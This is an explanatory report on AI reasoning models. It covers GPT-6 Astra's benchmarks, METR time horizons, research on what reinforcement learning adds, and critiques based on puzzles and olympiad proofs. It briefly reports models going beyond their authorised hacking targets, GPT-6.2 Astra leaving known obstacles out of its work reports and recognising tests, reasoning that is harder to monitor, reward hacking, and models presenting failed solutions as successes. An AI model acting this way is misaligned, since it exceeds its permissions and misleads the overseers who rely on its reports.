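The two scores come from different problem sets, but the correction can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems were faulty, as in FrontierMath as a whole, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them without receiving credit, adding that credit would have left its score below 50%. Astra wasn't responsible for most of the rise either, since OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%.

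Benchmark problems have known answers, but OpenAI also published two new results on prime numbers. The first concerns small gaps between primes. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. The second concerns unusually large gaps, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI released the proofs with an abridged chain of thought, so other mathematicians can check the arguments, but it is unclear how much of the first result came from the model.

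This work is closer to the fourth of OpenAI's five levels, systems that aid in invention, than anything o1 or o3 did. But it is still mathematics, where reasoning models have been strongest from the beginning.

On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They were written by a model it had not released, so they are not evidence about Astra. Many include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof is verified, a person must still check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and judge whether the result is new and valuable. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of the model's contribution to mathematics.

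### How long a task a model can finish

METR, the nonprofit that tested an early version of o1, measures progress in units of human time. It has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

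where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long.

Most people would not hand over work to an assistant that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours. With b = 0.7, success declines more gradually as tasks get longer, and the same model's 80% horizon would be 2.2 hours.

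METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May, just as the newest models were reaching 16 hours, it warned that values above that point were unreliable because its test set has too few tasks of that length. If a model completes nearly all of them, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% within the range METR can observe, and a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

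OpenAI's measurements of its own research are another reason for caution. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The improvement is rapid, but the October figures put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, well below METR's values for the strongest models. Real research depends on knowledge of a company's own systems and may lack the clear instructions and automatic grading of a test. A single time horizon also doesn't show how much success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

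Another group measured what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in this set too. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute obtained a horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

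This result makes it harder to see Astra as a straightforward continuation of o1. o1 was distinctive for writing out its steps, and Astra can now do without them on problems that take a person perhaps half an hour. RL may have taught the model to do more of the work internally, or a stronger base model may be responsible. OpenAI also reports that Astra solves problems with fewer written steps, which makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

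### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so even models with no benchmarks in common can be compared. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The change in trend comes five months before o1-preview, so its date fits reasoning training only loosely. However, such changes are hard to date precisely, and companies were developing the method before they released anything. A larger problem is that the index can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the companies' much higher spending on chips and data during those years. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI kept GPT-4o as its base model through the GPT-5 series. That would support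 a large role for RL at this one company until 2025, but the claim doesn't extend to Astra, for which OpenAI also credits advances in pretraining.

Epoch's index puts GPT-5 at 150 points in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Brockman's "generational leap" was therefore close to what one would have predicted by extending the trend since 2024. These scores are more consistent with his remark that AGI came in pieces than with the idea that Astra opened a new era.

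### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra for staying within such limits. In a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra had never done so. On September 9, OpenAI had added a caution to GPT-6 Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

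OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* points out that the comparison with Fable 5.2 is uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which another model had stepped in. OpenAI also ran GPT-6.2 Astra below the maximum reasoning setting and Fable 5.2 at the maximum, which helps explain the difference in cost.

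A financial analysis test gives a better idea of how dependable the new model is. According to OpenAI, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and about 91%, depending on how much its failures cluster on the same questions. A firm that needs the right number every time would still have to check its answers.

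Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the model's system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to contribute to AI research. In September, GPT-6 Astra resolved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the company's indicative threshold for that rating. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the change in risk rating.

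Mowshowitz was less reassured by OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He argued that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so he took the similar scores to mean that OpenAI was losing ground.

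## What the systems share, and what reinforcement learning adds

Four companies made the six systems in this table. The last column shows who measured the result that made each system famous.

| System | What was new | What the developer published | Who checked the headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Large-scale RL on long chains of thought | Scores and a safety report, but no training method | OpenAI alone; outsiders tested o1-preview on other tasks |
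| o3 | More RL, and a high score on ARC-AGI-1 | Scores, but no training method | ARC Prize, on a version that OpenAI never released |
| R1 | RL on a base model without worked examples (R1-Zero) | Parameters, training method and chain of thought | DeepSeek, though anyone can rerun the tests |
| Kimi k1.5 | RL on very long answers, and reasoning about images | Training method, but not the parameters | Moonshot AI alone |
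| Grok 4 | RL at the scale of pretraining, by xAI's account | Scores, but no training method | xAI; Epoch AI found an incremental gain in mathematics |
| GPT-6 Astra | Near-perfect play in unfamiliar games | Scores, a safety report and some proofs | ARC Prize, which got 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness |

The core of the method is RL on answers that a program can check, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek and Moonshot AI describe it in detail, and xAI says it used verifiable training data. OpenAI probably uses the same kind of reward for much of its RL, since o1 improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

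Reinforcement learning raises scores, but researchers disagree about why. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the gains will eventually run out, and further progress will depend on better base models.

### Comparing models over many attempts

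Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A single attempt isn't enough, because the trained model's score would rise in both cases. If training has added ability, the trained model should still score higher even when k is large.

Making exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Testers get a steadier one by making n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c right ones. For each problem they compute

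pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random include no right answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. When k equals n, the formula gives 1 for any problem with at least one right attempt, so one lucky success counts as much as a hundred.

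Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the trained model scores 50% and the base model scores 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. The base model scores higher from 14 attempts onward.

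The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But training has not enabled it to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve one that it could solve before.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models were mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals usually caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

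The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's test results as Yue and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
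| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in the single-attempt score and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by only 3 points and lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4. On the problems used for training, the single-attempt score kept rising, from 26.1% to 42.5%.

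Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve at least once. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the original had not solved.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, to test whether the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's reach. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because perplexity averages over every token, which can hide a single decisive step. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

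Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of current RL-trained models "remains bounded by that of its base model." They argue that a language model has too many possible texts to explore at random, so it mostly tries what its earlier training makes likely, and RL can reward only what the model tries. Distillation doesn't have this limit. A model that learned from R1's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k, because a teacher can supply reasoning the student would not have found.

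Strictly speaking, the base model can produce any solution, since it gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct proof. The claim that an ability was "already there" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. A developer can practically obtain a solution that turns up once in 100 attempts, but not one that turns up once in a billion.

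### "Aha" moments before training

DeepSeek took R1-Zero's tendency to stop and rethink as a sign that RL had led it to a new strategy. But Yue and colleagues cite studies by Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues (all 2025) that trace this reflective behaviour to base models. They also give their own example of it from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no RL for reasoning.

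In the problem, the 900 residents of a town own various combinations of four items, and the task is to find how many own all four. The model's first calculation gives a negative number. The model then writes that the number of residents cannot be negative, concludes that it has made an error, and starts again. Its second attempt leads to a contradiction, and its third gives the right answer, 73. So the habit of noticing an error and going back can occur without RL, though RL may have made it much more common.

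Yue and colleagues present this solution, picked by hand from 2,048 samples, as correct reasoning, but its last attempt contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds the owners of the four items to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

That example points to a serious objection to pass@k in mathematics. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

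To reduce this risk, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. That left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of six problems, and from the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

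Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as right only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version that another team had trained with RL. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a smaller reasoning model judged each one several times.

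The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

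The judge is the weak point because it was a small model trained on R1's solutions, so it may have been biased toward reasoning in the style of other RL-trained models. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and combined repeated verdicts in three ways, which guards against random errors but not a consistent bias.

A reward based only on the answer can improve the reasoning too. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α = 90%, faulty reasoning does so with probability β = 10%, and a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its standard deviation is about 0.44. Under GRPO, attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.46, and those with faulty reasoning get about −0.36. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common, as long as α is larger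 than β.

This argument holds even if RL only draws out existing ability, because the model has to reason correctly some of the time before RL can reward it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, correct reasoning on the AIME rose notably within the first 20 steps, which is easier to explain if the model already had most of the ability. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

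### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested models with too little training. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued this in 2025 with ProRL, a method for prolonged RL on many kinds of task. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning after long training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

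*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with the one it started from, and the results vary by task. In one set of puzzles, the model must colour the points in a network so that no two linked points match. On a hard version, the original model solved 12% of the puzzles in one attempt but 98% in 1,024, so the trained model's 96% in one attempt was a gain in reliability. On networks of 20 points, the original model solved none in one or two attempts, while the trained model solved 88% in one and 98% in two. That looks more like new ability, though two attempts are too few to show that the original model would never succeed. On some other tasks, the trained model could solve fewer problems than the original.

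The most direct evidence from 2026 suggests that RL both adds and removes ability. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts per problem. They tracked the problems the base model had failed in all 256 test attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total number it could solve fell.

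They explain this using the formula for pass@k. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, since (7/8)^256 is about 10^−15. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model favour a few solutions over others that it may need for different problems. Only problems that the model fails in all eight attempts have much room to improve, and GRPO gets no training signal from those.

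Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore trained another version only on problems where every attempt had failed, penalizing each wrong attempt instead of comparing it with the group's average. The model had no right answers to imitate and could only move away from its mistakes, but its pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. On the other three tests it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

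These results weaken the argument that a fall in pass@256 proves RL has taught nothing new. They don't show that the newly solved problems were impossible for the model before RL. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a modest rise in its success rate would look like a new ability.

A small amount of teaching had a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found problems at the edge of a model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8. This agrees with what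 Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and the method resembles DeepSeek's recipe for R1, which alternated written examples with RL. The limits of RL alone may therefore matter less for finished products, whose developers can combine methods, although a company with the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled what reinforcement learning (RL) adds either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL but active by the end, while many others only grew stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changed what a model wrote without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of what a model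 computes.

### How reliability can become ability

The two sides may be closer than they seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves skills a model already has, and that this alone can enable it to solve new problems. Small gains in the reliability of each step add up over a long chain of reasoning, as they do in an agent's long tasks.

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 55 million attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can then solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before, without having learned any new kind of step.

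In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) similarly found from their own training runs that base models can already perform single acts of complex reasoning, such as checking a result, and that RL leads a model to join them into a sustained process. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises other experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, and calls it unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

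This account fits most of the evidence. It explains why short problems show gains mainly in reliability, and why longer ones can show what looks like new ability. None of these experiments shows RL creating a basic skill that the base model lacked entirely, but they don't rule it out at larger scale. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps in the run above, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Outsiders can't compare o1 or Astra with their base models, because OpenAI doesn't release those.

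### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some gains from RL may have little to do with reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that some model families improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so a model can't learn mathematics from it. The training must have brought out something the models could already do.

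Part of the effect may come from how models present their answers. A grading program usually checks for the final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a base model may solve a problem but put the answer elsewhere. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a right answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test. They suggest that brief RL partly teaches a model to follow instructions and display its answer, which could explain gains from very small or imperfect training signals. This explanation works better for partly right rewards than for random ones, which don't depend on the answer's format.

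The finding casts doubt on earlier studies that trained one family of models and attributed the rise in scores to the reward. Such a study needs to test more than one family and include a comparison run with random rewards. The problem affects both sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability, because most of the experiments used Qwen models.

The possibility that gains come from better presentation is a smaller problem for the best-known results. DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model with the same base as R1-Zero, could already present an answer properly but scored only about half as high on the AIME, so better presentation could explain at most a minor part of R1-Zero's gain.

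### Transfer to other fields

For a claim about general intelligence, whether RL's gains spread to other fields matters more than whether RL creates new ability. If training on mathematics and programming also made a model's existing abilities in law, medicine and management reliable, that would be a large step toward generality, even if RL created no new ability. But if RL created entirely new ability only in fields where developers had supplied problems and a way to check the answers, they would have to extend the model one field at a time, and they could not extend it to fields where nobody could write a checker.

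Chen, Min and colleagues take the hopeful view that long reasoning is a universal way of thinking, which carries over to other fields once a model has mastered it in one. They support this with their own earlier work on distillation, so their evidence doesn't show that the effects of reinforcement learning spread in the same way.

The experiments on pass@k give only limited evidence. The model that Yue and colleagues trained on olympiad problems more than doubled its score on MATH-500, but that benchmark also tests mathematics. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers in free form. They put this down to the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. If they are right, training on school competition problems was too narrow to improve this model even on physics exercises.

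The commercial models show a similar pattern. o1-preview was no better than GPT-4o at some language tasks, and R1-Zero was much worse at general requests than R1, which had more varied training.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), written by many of the researchers behind ProRL, reports much broader gains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems from five fields. Its average score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Because the model was trained in all five fields, these gains show that one model can learn many subjects through RL, but not that learning one helps with another. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the right place, which the original model often failed to do. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress,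 which NVIDIA attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

A cleaner test, which none of these experiments included, would be to train a model with RL on mathematics and programming alone, then compare it with the original model on unrelated work such as legal analysis.

### Training without a checkable answer

If gains don't spread by themselves, developers have to find rewards for other fields. One approach is to keep only questions that a program or another model can mark. NVIDIA started with 274,000 science problems that other researchers had extracted automatically from existing texts. It kept about 25,000, those where GPT-4o judged that R1's answer agreed with the reference solution. This removed many faulty problems, but it also removed every problem R1 got wrong, so the new model practised only on questions R1 could already answer.

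Developers can also reward a model for the part of a task that a program can check. One of NVIDIA's training examples asks for an essay about machine learning in three paragraphs. A program can count the paragraphs but not assess the essay's quality, so the model gets full marks for a dull or mistaken essay as long as it has three paragraphs.

A reward model can judge the quality of a whole essay, but using one brings back the risk of reward hacking. DeepSeek used such rewards only briefly for R1 for this reason. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes teaching a model to reason from demonstrations, without a checker. Demonstrations exist in many fields that have no answer key, including law and medicine. But they cost more to collect than program-checked rewards, and they may limit what a model discovers, as DeepSeek feared with R1-Zero.

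So far, developers have broadened their models largely by training them in more fields, as xAI did with Grok 4 and Moonshot AI with K3. This breadth counts fully toward AGI under OpenAI's economic definition, but much less under Chollet's, because the developer has prepared the model for each kind of work in advance.

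## Where the reasoning breaks down

An average score doesn't distinguish between three ways a model can fail. It can know a correct method but make a mistake in carrying it out (a failure of execution), or be unable to find a valid argument (a failure of reasoning). It can also reach an answer for one reason and give another in its chain of thought (unfaithfulness). Critics of reasoning models have found evidence of all three, and each has different implications for general intelligence.

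### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted scores on mathematics exams, partly because the questions may leak into training data. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, for example, but models did worse. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

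- Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a line swap sides
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there
- Blocks World, in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs. The player moves all the smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

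Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better, even when the standard models could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

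The result on medium-sized puzzles is evidence that training for reasoning does more than reduce the number of attempts a model needs. On MATH-500, however, the standard models matched the reasoning models when given the same number of tokens.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Since the models no longer had to find the method, this suggests that their main difficulty was carrying it out.

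### What the replies changed

The best-known reply came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three main objections.

The first objection was that some solutions were too long to write down. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disc solution but not a 13-disc one. Models also sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine discs, well below the limit. Apple's team later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed out that the first mistake usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs.

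The second objection was that the models had scored zero on some puzzles that had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version but maintained that their conclusion still held, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. The experiment shows that the models could state a correct method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work one out, because the program appears in many textbooks. Apple's team objected that allowing programs would not test a model's own ability to follow steps, much as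 allowing calculators would defeat the purpose of an exam on solving integrals by hand.

Small errors can also cause an apparent collapse, because they add up over a long solution, as they do in an agent's tasks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve 73% of five-disc puzzles, but only 8% of eight-disc puzzles and almost no ten-disc puzzles.

This probably explains part of Apple's result, but not all of it. Claude got past move 100 without a mistake with 10 discs, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not predict that. The researchers also ran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight discs. That rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, though the most probable token can also be wrong.

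*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the disputed puzzles with the flaws corrected. It asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so long answers were no longer a problem. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. This looks like more than careless execution, since a player who starts from the middle of the puzzle has to work out which part of the method comes next.

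The correction reversed Apple's result on the river crossings. Gemini reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so 100 pairs need 197 easy crossings. The smaller puzzles where Gemini did worst have far fewer valid solutions.

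*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of automatically generated reasoning problems, gives an example of a failure of execution. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning mode, started a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi correctly but broke the rules at move 23 by placing a disc on a smaller one. It continued to move 63 and presented the puzzle as solved. Seven discs require at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

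Apple's result still shows that several leading models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a simple procedure for a few hundred steps without outside help. The claim that reasoning models face "fundamental barriers" is too broad to rest on four puzzles and a handful of models, and later systems have made it less plausible. GPT-6 Astra, using its developer's memory features, played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly. But those games show the player the new position after every move, whereas the models Apple tested had to write the whole solution without seeing the result of any move.

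How much this weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. It matters little under OpenAI's economic definition, provided the model writes a program when it needs one, because an employer would not mind getting a program instead of a list of 1,023 moves. It matters more under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores working memory as a separate ability.

### Proofs without an answer key

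The US mathematical olympiad (USAMO) requires students to write full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four judges with experience at or near national olympiad team level marked the proofs out of 7, with two judges for each problem.

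| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

The team added the four highest-scoring models after its first round of marking. At least three of them were released after the problems were public, so leaked solutions may have helped them. The weaker models, including two not shown here, produced 168 proofs. Only one of these, Grok 3's proof of the first problem, earned full marks.

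At its highest setting, o3-mini had answered 86.6% of that year's AIME questions correctly, but it earned only 2% of the marks here. Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a proof. In the judges' notes, the most common errors were unjustified or faulty steps, and some models dismissed a crucial step as "trivial". Models also often checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce a correct AIME answer but isn't a proof.

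Some errors seemed to come directly from RL on final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box, as grading programs often require, even on problems that didn't need one. On a problem that asked for all whole numbers with a certain property, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualified but then gave 2 as its final answer.

The models also almost always claimed to have succeeded. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it had no rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, according to Petrov and colleagues.

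Four months later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Grok 4 had earned only 12% when MathArena tested it on the same exam.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and Yang that helps explain the gap. Huang and Yang also reached gold-medal level, using models publicly available in 2025, by having the models check and revise their proofs several times. The public models could therefore produce much better proofs than they usually gave in a single attempt. OpenAI found a similar gain from choosing among many programs written by o1, but Huang and Yang had the models do the checking too.

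### Who marks the proofs

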